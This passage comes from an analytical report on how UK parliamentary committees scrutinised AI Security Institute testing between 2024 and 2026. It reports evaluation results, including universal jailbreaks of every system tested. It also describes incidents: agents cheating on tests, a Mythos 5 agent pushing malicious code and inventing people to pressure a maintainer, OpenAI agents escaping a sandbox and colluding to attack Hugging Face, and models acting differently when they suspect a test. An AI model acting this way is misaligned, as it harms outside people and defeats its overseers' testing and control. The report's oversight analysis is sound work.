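The committee was less rigorous about existential risk. It judged that the white paper's description of the risk as "high impact but low probability" appeared accurate. It wanted regulators to focus on present harms, and the national security services to take the lead on existential risk with the institute's support. Its main sources were the government's discussion paper for Bletchley, which described two ways people might lose control of AI, and an interim version of Yoshua Bengio's international scientific report, which found no consensus among experts on how likely the worst outcomes were. That disagreement is a reason to be unsure of the probability, and the committee did not explain why it favoured a low one. The institute had published evaluations of five released models three days before the committee's report went to print.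 The committee mentioned them but did not describe the findings.

The Lords had assessed catastrophic risk more thoroughly than the MPs. They defined a catastrophe by number of deaths, made forecasts for three and ten years, and cited experiments, although some of these were a poor fit. The MPs gave no threshold or period for their judgement, so it is almost impossible to check. They also discussed terrorism and loss of control together under existential risk, while the Lords separated catastrophe from extinction and treated catastrophe as the more pressing problem. Clark's committee quoted the Lords report on black boxes and open source, but did not use its risk assessment. It was more sympathetic to people worried about existential risk, which it wrote "should not be ignored", whereas the Lords called such concerns exaggerated. Both committees wanted ministers to concentrate on nearer-term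 dangers. The Lords asked for powers to suspend or recall a model, while the MPs asked to be told what had happened when the government tested one.

### What the committee asked to know, and what it learned

The committee's most useful contribution was its list of questions about the institute, because full answers would have let Parliament use the results of private tests as evidence. The reply, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), appeared on 10 January 2025, more than seven months after the report. This was well past the usual deadline, though the election accounts for some of the delay.

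According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the institute was still working with several developers, but the government said it could not publish many of the details because they were commercially sensitive. *Governance of AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, reports that the government also said it was still working to secure access agreements with frontier developers for testing before and after release. The table compares these summaries with the committee's requests.

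| What the committee asked the government to disclose | What the two summaries record |
| --- | --- |
| Models the institute had tested before release | None named |
| The nature of the tests | No details |
| A summary of the findings | None |
| Changes that developers made as a result | None |
| Changes that developers declined to make | None |
| Models the institute could not get, and why | None named; work on access agreements continued |
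| Developers that had refused access, and their reasons | None named |

Commercial sensitivity justifies some of these gaps better than others. The details of a test can reveal how an unreleased product works, and a description of a failed safeguard can help an attacker. Companies might also stop cooperating if the government published every request they turned down. But the name of a model already on sale is hardly a secret. Ministers could also have said, without naming any company, how many models the institute had asked developers to change and how many they had then changed. The institute had published an evaluation of an Anthropic model two months earlier, so the government could disclose some results.

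The reply did not settle the April 2024 dispute either. If officials were still working on access agreements fourteen months after Bletchley, some companies had probably not signed one. That does not show that any had refused, and the committee had asked for names so that Parliament could tell refusals from unfinished agreements.

### The promised bill

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 planned to replace some of these voluntary promises with law. Its first King's Speech announced binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models, and Lord Vallance restated this plan to peers in November. In January 2025, the government agreed with Clark's former committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would consult on its proposals shortly, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

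Peter Kyle, Donelan's Labour successor, made the same commitment in a written statement on 3 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He described "highly targeted legislation" for a handful of companies. The legislation would strengthen the institute's role and build on the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 developers, by the count of Clark's committee, promised to assess and manage severe risks. The government repeated his statement in the Lords the same day (UK Parliament, *The Government response to the Call for Views on the cyber security*, 2025).

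Ministers did not say whether the institute would be able to demand access to models. In its reply to the committee, the government said that a legal footing would strengthen the institute's role in leading "voluntary collaboration with AI developers", as Wiggin quotes it. Such a footing could make the institute permanent without giving it any power over companies. The separate requirements on developers might have included a duty to share models before release, but Kyle did not mention one in his statement. MPs therefore could not tell whether the bill would have prevented the dispute over access.

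The bill did not follow. On 28 October 2025, Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, answered a written question about making pre-release testing compulsory. He described AISI's work as a voluntary collaboration with developers and said it had tested more than 30 models since November 2023. That was far more than the few older models Donelan had mentioned. But AISI tests models after release as well as before, so the total does not show how often companies kept their Bletchley promise.

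In May 2026, an MP asked what concrete steps the government would take to move beyond non-binding agreements. According to Westminster Brief, the minister began by pointing to regulations that already applied, much as another minister had in the Lords that January.

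## What the AI Security Institute published and withheld, 2024 to 2026

The government named no models in its reply to Clark's committee, but AISI had already published three sets of test results, two of them on named models. The table lists AISI's main publications alongside events in Parliament at the time.

| Date | What AISI published | Models named? | In Parliament |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
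| 20 May 2024 | Tests of five released models | No | Clark's committee was about to print its final report |
| 19 November 2024 | Joint test with the US of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | Peers debated the Lords report two days later |
| 18 December 2024 | Joint test with the US of OpenAI's o1 | Yes | The government replied to Clark's committee three weeks later |
| December 2025 | Trends across more than 30 models | No | In January, a minister declined to say which models AISI was testing |
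| May 2026 | The pace of progress on cyber tasks | Yes | Peers asked about Anthropic's newest models in June |
| 4 August 2026 | An incident during its own testing | Yes | Byrne's committee held its hearing in October |
| 2 December 2026 | Models' awareness of being tested | Yes | Byrne's committee had reported two weeks earlier |

### Five models named after colours

In its first results, AISI (2024) described tests of five language models already on the market, calling them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that nobody outside AISI knew which models these were, or whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

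The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. AISI used 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 for university students, and 10 private challenges of its own. The best models solved more than half of the high-school challenges but made little progress on the university ones. AISI allowed three attempts at each challenge and counted it as solved if any attempt worked. This scoring is generous, because a model with a 20 percent chance of success per attempt would get credit about half the time.

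AISI also asked the models more than 600 private questions about chemistry and biology, and compared their answers with those of human experts, who had web search and up to an hour per question. Most of the models did about as well as the experts. But the comparison relied on only two or three experts in three of the four subject areas. AISI used another model to mark the answers, and its marks often differed from those of human markers on partial credit. The tests measured knowledge rather than uplift, which AISI said it was starting to study with randomised trials.

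When run as agents, two of the models completed 20 to 40 percent of software tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and none that would take more than four hours. This broadly matched METR's 2023 findings.

AISI tested the safeguards of four of the models by asking harmful questions, first plainly and then with simple tricks. When it used the tricks and tried each question five times, every model complied at least once with almost every question. The tricks barely reduced the models' accuracy on similar harmless questions, so the harmful answers were probably accurate too. Lyric Jain and Stuart Russell had also told the Lords that safeguards were weak, but with far less detail about how anyone had tested them.

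Three days before AISI published these results, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies the social effects of AI, had criticised the approach. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument that developers can game tests by training models on them, and that tests cannot establish whether a product is safe in real conditions. AISI's results partly answered the first point, because models did about as well on its private hacking challenges as on the public ones. AISI conceded the second, writing that its work gave no assurance that any model was "safe" or "unsafe".

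### Joint tests with the United States

AISI had begun testing unreleased models by 5 February 2024, according to its list of posts. The public first heard about some of these tests from companies. The online commentary *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's disclosure that AISI had tested a near-final version of the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. AISI's list has no post about that test. The commentary guesses that AISI was given very limited access, because Anthropic would have mentioned greater access.

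Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reported that AISI and its American counterpart had tested the model before release. The two institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release. Anthropic could therefore use the results when deciding whether to release the model, but Parliament did not have them in time to comment on that decision.

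US AISI and UK AISI (2024) described their methods at length and printed the instructions they gave to an automated grader in the American safeguard tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) puts "joint" in quotation marks because the institutes ran separate tests of biological, cyber, software and safety capabilities. For biology, MLex mentions only American results. The institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1 a month after the first evaluation. OpenAI and the developer of the first model both allowed their models to be named, which makes it harder to argue that naming a model is always too sensitive.

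### Two years of results in one report

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 models without identifying them. Readers can see how the best scores changed over time but cannot compare companies.

In one study, AISI measured the biological uplift that the Lords committee had lacked evidence on. People without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol for viral recovery, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical effect depends on how many people succeeded without one. If one in ten did, about one in three would succeed with a model, and if one in fifty did, about one in eleven would.

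This is much better evidence than the MIT classroom exercise because it has a comparison group and the effect is too large to be due to chance, but it still concerns written instructions. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that selected AI-written protocols were feasible, and reported that novices in its internal studies could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks with a model's help. Novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this may be because keen or able novices used it more.

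AISI also reported new results on whether AI agents could spread by themselves. On 11 simplified tasks, such as buying computing power, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were still weaker at the later stages, such as copying themselves onto new machines and staying there, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in the real world.

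AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system it tested. Finding one took 10 minutes of expert work for one system and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, called this a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That claim is too broad, because the comparison covers two systems and one heavily protected subject, biological misuse, and AISI stressed that basic techniques still worked on some other recent systems.

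AISI thought it might be underestimating what the models could do, partly because it often lacked access to fine-tuning tools. Matt Clifford had told MPs in 2023 that if customers could retrain a model, testers had to be able to as well. If customers had fine-tuning tools that AISI lacked, companies were not meeting this minimum standard.

### The length of a cyber task

In May 2026, AISI published the cyber measure that Narayan later cited to Parliament. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how it works. AISI gives each task in a set of self-contained hacking tasks a length, which is the time a human expert would need to complete it. It then runs a model on all the tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time.

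Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning AISI would expect it to succeed four times in five on tasks like those in AISI's tests that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself might take more or less time. To keep models comparable, AISI limits each one to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Ministers round this to five months. At the 4.7-month rate, a time horizon would grow about 34-fold in two years (2^(24/4.7)), for example from 16 minutes to about nine hours.

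Small differences in the doubling time greatly change the increase over two years. A doubling time of five months gives a 28-fold increase, while eight months, AISI's estimate from November 2025, gives an eightfold one. When AISI recalculated the trend with each model left out in turn, it got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which correspond to increases between 58-fold and 28-fold. The two-year figures are also partly extrapolation, because only about 15 months had passed between late 2024 and the estimate, enough for roughly a ninefold increase. AISI warned against treating its curve as a forecast.

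Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon did much better than the trend predicted. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where the model would start to fail. The human times were another weakness, because AISI had timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

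Other researchers got similar results using different methods. METR's data on software tasks gave a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months. The rapid growth is therefore unlikely to be specific to AISI's tasks.

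The growth is harder to interpret for real attacks, which involve many steps and face defenders. An attack that required ten tasks in a row, each with an 80 percent chance of success and no retries, would succeed about 11 percent of the time. But a real attacker could retry some steps and use more than 2.5 million tokens.

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real attack because a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish on a simulated company network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. This is only weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better, because two equally capable models that each succeeded about half the time would differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. The networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI wrote that its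 results did not show how these abilities would work against defended systems.

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had completed before. AISI had already published pre-deployment results for an earlier version with the same name, and a committee that relied on those results would have underestimated the newer version.

By July 2026, AISI had found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. Any delay from safeguards on closed models may therefore be short.

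### Agents on the live internet

A model can also get a good score by cheating. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks, for example by looking up solutions online or attacking the testing software. AISI reads its test records by hand before publishing capability results, and it believed that no successful cheating had affected its published scores. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time.

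In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible. The model responded by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt failed, but it gave AISI clear evidence that an agent with internet access might go well beyond its task.

AISI published this on 21 July. Four days later, agents in another of its evaluations began to target real people. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges and had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times, according to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August.

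| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and AISI shut everything down within an hour. It found no resulting harm, but admitted that only human vigilance had prevented harm in several cases.

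Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21 percent of its runs, but that is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. In some runs, AISI had misconfigured the instructions, so finishing the task wrongly appeared to the agent to require going beyond it. AISI had also not told agents to leave outsiders alone. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Misconfiguration does not fully explain the results, though, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

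*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. For about two months, AISI was not running the tests most relevant to the summer's incidents.

Later that month, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation with simulated targets. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, but gave bad reasons for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would hurt real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was worst in Mythos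 5.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the same count of nine runs out of 43. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because they were better at recognising a test.

### When a model suspects a test

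Researchers call this second possibility evaluation awareness. O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model which recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better than it otherwise would. For its trends report, AISI had searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for deliberate underperformance. It found no model that wrote about doing this, but in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently.

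A year later, the problem looked much more serious. On 2 December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend.

If a reliable model and an unreliable one both follow the rules whenever they suspect a test, testers who put each through 500 scenarios might see no violations from either and be unable to tell them apart. If a model mentioned suspecting a test in 96 percent of the scenarios, only 20 would remain. Finding no violations in those 20 would rule out only violation rates above about 14 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Even those 20 results are doubtful, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

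The 96 percent figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. A model might consider that possibility, dismiss it and carry on as usual, or it might have the same suspicion during ordinary work. To find out, testers would need to compare its behaviour with and without the suspicion. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluation awareness undermines evaluations as evidence and will be harder to detect as models improve.

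Bad behaviour in a test is more informative than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated, since Mythos 5 had concluded that real people were simulated. Evaluation awareness also matters less when a model succeeds in a capability test. It most undermines a clean record in a behavioural test, the kind of result that ministers and companies would most like to cite.

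### What ministers would not say

In October 2025, Narayan told Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models, but he did not name them. An MP then pointed out that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied on 14 January 2026 that the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing or access, because of commercial and security sensitivities. He added that AISI aimed to publish results where it could.

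Part of the answer was already public. Seven weeks earlier, AISI had posted about its tests of a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, which was still Anthropic's newest Opus model when Narayan replied. He could have referred the MP to that post.

In February, an MP asked how the science department defined loss of control over AI, and whether other departments used the same definition. Narayan's answer in March described AISI's research on the subject but didn't define the term. Without a definition, a committee can't easily tell which test results would show that the risk was growing.

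Narayan was more forthcoming in the Commons in May, when he said that AISI had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, including with Anthropic over Mythos, according to Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" could mean a full evaluation or a few meetings. In the same exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds said that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. Narayan answered that many of the images were illegal, but did not say whether AISI had tested that version of Grok. MPs therefore could not tell whether a test had missed the problem, xAI had ignored a warning, or nobody had tested for it.

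The Lords had a similar exchange on 16 June, a week after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for general use. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, the minister volunteered that AISI had tested both models before release. One peer then said that AISI had found ways round the models' safeguards before the launch, including weaknesses that could let users obtain instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had gone ahead anyway. The peer asked for a law letting AISI delay or prevent such a launch.

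The minister confirmed again that AISI had tested the models, and spoke about the government's advice to businesses. She neither confirmed nor denied that AISI had found the weaknesses, and said that existing regulators were best placed to deal with AI risks in their sectors.

The peer's claim was plausible, since AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system in its trends report. For the same reason, the claim alone did not show that Anthropic had acted recklessly. To judge that, peers would have needed to know how much effort the weaknesses took to find, whether Anthropic had fixed them before the launch, and how useful the resulting answers were. The minister could have said whether the weaknesses had been fixed without helping anyone misuse the models.

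### How much secrecy is justified?

The case for confidentiality is strongest for methods. Details of a weakness could help attackers. Test questions lose their value once they are public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or not. AISI wrote its own private questions partly for this reason.

Companies are free to refuse AISI access to their models, so it may also have to keep some findings secret to get that access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. That was in September, a month after AISI published its account of Mythos 5's behaviour, though the timing alone does not show that publicity was the reason.

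But if AISI must be discreet to keep its access, the companies it tests have some influence over what Parliament learns about them. Anonymous results also protect the companies with the weakest safeguards. AISI found that the strength of safeguards varied mainly with how much effort a developer put into them, but a hospital or government department that read the trends report could not tell which products to avoid. Companies would have more reason to improve their safeguards if customers could compare them.

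Withholding the names of tested models is the hardest part of AISI's secrecy to defend. Anthropic disclosed AISI's tests in its own documents, AISI named several models once they were on sale, and ministers sometimes named them too. Attackers would have learned almost nothing from a list of tested models published a month or so after each release. The list would also have let committees ask about models missing from it, which they could do for Mythos 5.1 only because somebody had spoken to a newspaper.

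## Committee work on AI from January to September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google in January 2026, about a month after AISI published its trends report. In that report, AISI said it had found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. The committees of 2023 had received almost no test results from the government. By September 2026, the Treasury Committee and Dame Chi Onwurah's science committee had also asked about frontier models. But members seldom asked witnesses about test results, and they tended to base their questions on things that had gone wrong.

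### What Google, Meta and Microsoft said about testing

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, began an inquiry in July 2025 into whether existing law protected people's rights from AI. It concentrated on discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting redress, but also invited people who study more extreme possibilities. The witnesses on 17 December 2025 were Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that people will not be able to control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton business school (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025).

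On 21 January, the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from Alexandria Walden, Google's global head of human rights. She said that Google tested its models before launch, had executives review the risks, and kept monitoring afterwards. Baroness Lawrence asked what would happen if an AI "decided to go rogue", and Walden described the same process. Tom Gordon, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked what he should tell constituents who wrote to him about human extinction. She referred him to Google's papers on severe risks and on artificial general intelligence. She gave no test scores and no example of a model that Google had delayed or changed because of a test, and members did not ask for any.

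Members were more interested in a recent incident. The chief constable of West Midlands Police had stepped down the week before, after his force relied on false information from another company's AI. Baroness Kennedy said the AI had described terrible events at a football match that never took place. The case led members to ask who should be responsible when a model invents something, and Walden replied that it depended on the harm and on who had done what. But a single incident can't show how often models make things up. Walden said Google's testing helped to reduce such errors, so the company presumably had figures that members could have asked for.

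Five weeks later the committee questioned Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, and Ginny Badanes, who runs Microsoft's Tech for Society programme. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Sherman says that Meta checks its most advanced models before release for risks such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and publishes details of its evaluations. Badanes says that Microsoft's equivalent policy also covers advanced autonomy and loss of human control. Both were describing procedures, and a company can follow its procedure perfectly and still release a dangerous model if it has set the pass mark too low.

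Badanes said that Microsoft checks for bias by breaking its results down by group, which can reveal problems that don't show in an overall score. A speech-recognition model could score 95 percent overall while understanding 97 percent of sentences from the nine-tenths of users with common accents and only 77 percent from everyone else. She did not say what Microsoft had found when it analysed its own models this way.

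Sherman told Lord Murray that AIs are "pretty good" at judging how confident they should be in an answer. Researchers can test this by checking whether about 90 percent of the answers that a model gives with 90 percent confidence are right, but Sherman offered no such figure. He also called Meta's open models a "glass box", because anybody could download and examine them. Outsiders can test an open model without permission, but downloading it does not solve the black box problem.

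Lord Rook asked both companies how they were managing the risk of human extinction. Badanes thought extinction was unlikely but would be extremely serious. Sherman called extreme risks "remote" and expected AI to improve gradually, which would leave time to evaluate each advance and build safeguards. Three months later, AISI reported that two new models had done far better on cyber tasks than its trend predicted, which counts against his expectation of gradual improvement, at least in cybersecurity.

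Sherman did mention one set of outside tests, in which AISI and its counterparts abroad had used Meta's Llama and other models to work out how governments could test models together. He described this as a success for cooperation but did not say how Llama had performed. He also said that such evaluations could lead a developer to withdraw a model, though that does not work for open models such as Llama.

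### The minister and the jailbreak result

Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at the science department, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights later the same afternoon. Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which regulators could stop a company from deploying an AI system if they found serious risks. He pointed to the legal conditions on automated decision-making and said that most other rules applied after release. When she compared this with the approval a new medicine needs, he replied that AI was more like the internet, and that AISI's testing before release made up for the lack of prior approval.

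At a hearing on 4 February, Chakrabarti told Narayan that three regulators had appeared before the committee and that none could approve or reject a new AI product. AISI could fill only part of this gap, because it had no power to stop a release either. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that at least 13 UK regulators had responsibilities touching on AI, but none existed specifically to regulate it.

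Onwurah, attending as a guest, then raised AISI's finding that every system's safeguards had failed. This was the only time in the hearings with Google, Meta, Microsoft and the minister that a member put a frontier test result to a witness. In a single question, she asked whether Narayan was confident that the UK could cope, whether he planned to put AISI on a statutory footing, and why it had changed its name, which he addressed first.

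Narayan said he had "some assurance" because AISI had some of the world's best people, but he would not claim to be deeply confident. He did not dispute the finding or say what the government would do about it. The chair moved on because time was short. Onwurah might have got further with a narrower question. AISI had found that some systems took much longer to break than others, so she could have asked how many hours the government considered enough and which companies fell short.

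Narayan argued that AISI did not need a statutory footing because it already had better access to unreleased models than anyone else in the world. This argument depended on companies cooperating, and in September Anthropic reportedly declined to cooperate over Claude Mythos 5.1.

He had already softened his position at a parliamentary hearing on 8 July, where he said that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He again stressed that AISI was already getting recent models before deployment. OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face break-in until 21 July, so public alarm about it can't explain the change.

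### The Treasury Committee's letters

On 25 June 2026, Dame Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, wrote about frontier models to several public bodies, including the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on cyber defence. The NCSC answered her letter, *Correspondence from the Chair to the National Cyber Security Centre* (2026), on 16 July, and the committee published the exchange on 2 September. The NCSC wrote its answer five days before OpenAI's disclosure, so MPs reading it in September needed to allow for what had happened since.

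In the Bank's answer, dated 9 July, its governor cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 as evidence that Anthropic's Mythos was no longer the only model with such strong cyber abilities (Bailey, 2026). He accepted that frontier models could plan and carry out attacks by themselves in test environments, but explained that this did not show they could reliably attack a well-defended target. The best models still seemed to struggle to work persistently and without detection, and they were expensive to run at scale.

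He then asked how long the most powerful versions of the models would remain limited to trusted partners. Developers were likely to offer them more widely, and he warned that safeguards against misuse were not always reliable. Open-weight models would also eventually gain similar abilities. Anthropic had already widened access a month earlier by launching a safeguarded version of Mythos 5 for general use.

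Bailey also described a danger that does not require an attacker. If banks and their suppliers have to install many more software fixes much faster, they will make more mistakes, and some of these will put services out of action. Better safeguards against hackers would not solve this problem. Anthropic said that by 22 May its Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software, the freely available code on which many companies rely. Some may not be real flaws, but somebody still has to check them and fix the real ones.

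As a result, the Bank expected its cyber exercises to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once. It was also considering whether banks should be able to rebuild important systems from scratch in an isolated environment, or keep a stand-in system that could provide a minimum service. Such preparations also help after an ordinary hack or a faulty software update, so Bailey could justify them without predicting a successful attack.

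Hillier's committee got less information about individual banks. Bailey said much of what the Bank knew about particular firms' defences was confidential. MPs could therefore see how the regulator interpreted AISI's results but could not judge whether any particular bank was ready.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

Twelve days after Bailey wrote, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked a real company. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. According to eWeek, OpenAI said the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in the software that ran the test, reached the internet, and then used a series of weaknesses in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Attackers often combine flaws this way, using the access they gain from one to reach the next.

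OpenAI said the models were looking for the solutions to the test. METR, whose 2023 agent experiments the Lords had cited, investigated independently and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They mostly seemed to be trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

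The difference is small but useful for preventing a repeat. A developer who believes that agents are looking for the answers will hide the answers better, but if the agents are mainly looking for information on how to score well, the developer also has to worry about any system that contains clues about the marking.

Other companies had trouble with their own tests that summer. On 6 August, Meta disclosed that a mistake in setting up a test by the security firm Irregular had let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a weakness in an outside service. Sherman had told the human rights committee in February that Meta's evaluations helped protect the public from dangerous models. That may well have been true, but the incident showed that evaluations can also create risks.

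### What an incident can prove

AISI's tests on undefended practice networks did not show whether agents could break into a real company with defences. The Hugging Face break-in showed that they could, but a single successful attack did not show that they could do it reliably.

Testers count every attempt, so they can calculate a rate, but people usually hear about an accident without learning how many similar runs ended safely. The rate matters because one break-in in ten tests would be far more worrying than one in a thousand.

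METR's figures show that about 58 percent of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. If each agent had decided separately, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, but the agents were exchanging messages. A few may have found the way in and drawn hundreds of others after them, which would make the attack more like a single event than 1,200 experiments. Another group of agents in the same test might not have attacked at all.

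Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report is also misleading. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more bad behaviour than one that hardly looks, so a clean record may mean excellent control or poor monitoring. This is a strong argument for compulsory reporting, but reporting rules would help much less without monitoring rules, because a company can't report what it has not noticed.

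Testers can also change one thing at a time. They might give the same agent the same task with and without an order to leave outside systems alone, to see what difference the order makes. After an accident, investigators have only the records of what happened, though they can sometimes recreate the conditions with simulated targets, as AISI did with Mythos 5. Testers can use an incident to decide what to look for, then run a new test to check whether the incident was a one-off.

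### Four questions and a ministerial statement

In a House of Commons letter dated 4 September, Onwurah asked Narayan four questions about the Hugging Face incident. Three days later, Narayan made a written statement to Parliament about the summer's incidents. It addressed some of the same issues but was not a reply to Onwurah's letter.

| What Onwurah asked | What the statement contained |
| --- | --- |
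| What did the incident mean for the UK's AI safety framework? | A promise to consider clearer or stronger protections in cybersecurity guidance and a forthcoming code of practice |
| What reporting requirements applied, and were they adequate? | Nothing about reporting requirements |
| What had the government discussed with developers about containing models, and how confident was it in their tests before release? | An account of AISI's work with developers, with no judgement of the developers' own tests |
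| Were voluntary commitments still enough? | A promise to step up efforts "where required" |

The second gap is the most serious. Parliament had learned of these incidents mainly because OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI chose to report them. Without a reporting requirement, ministers and committees could not know what share of incidents they were seeing.

Narayan announced £115 million for two programmes, one on biological security and one to build a government team that could respond to incidents involving AI agents. The second is a sensible response to the summer's events because it will be useful even if nobody can say how likely the next incident is. He also warned of a significant risk to public safety and national security if AI improved faster than the techniques for controlling it. In February, he had told the human rights committee that he welcomed a shift from talk of "super long-term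 risk" to harms that people were already experiencing. By September, loss of control over agents had begun to be a present harm as well as a long-term risk.

Narayan said that existing good practice would have prevented the incidents, but also that the organisations affected had all met the cybersecurity standards that applied where they were based. These claims are hard to reconcile unless he meant good practice by the companies running the agents rather than by the victims. In that case, meeting the standards had not protected the victims, who had to rely on how carefully someone else ran a test. That is a good argument for legal duties on developers, which Narayan did not propose.

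The rest of Onwurah's letter concerned Matt Clifford, who had explained the Bletchley testing agreement to MPs in 2023. He had accepted a global lobbying role with Anthropic and intended to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public body that funds ambitious research, much of it involving AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She asked what would stop him sharing commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by excluding him from certain decisions. The Lords had asked similar questions about Ian Hogarth three years earlier.

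### The human rights report

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, a week after Narayan's statement. The committee wanted a dedicated AI bill. It objected that the law mostly applied when somebody deployed an AI system, and let powerful developers pass responsibility to their customers. For example, an employer that buys software to sort job applications may be held responsible for discrimination it could not detect or correct, because only the developer knows how the model works.

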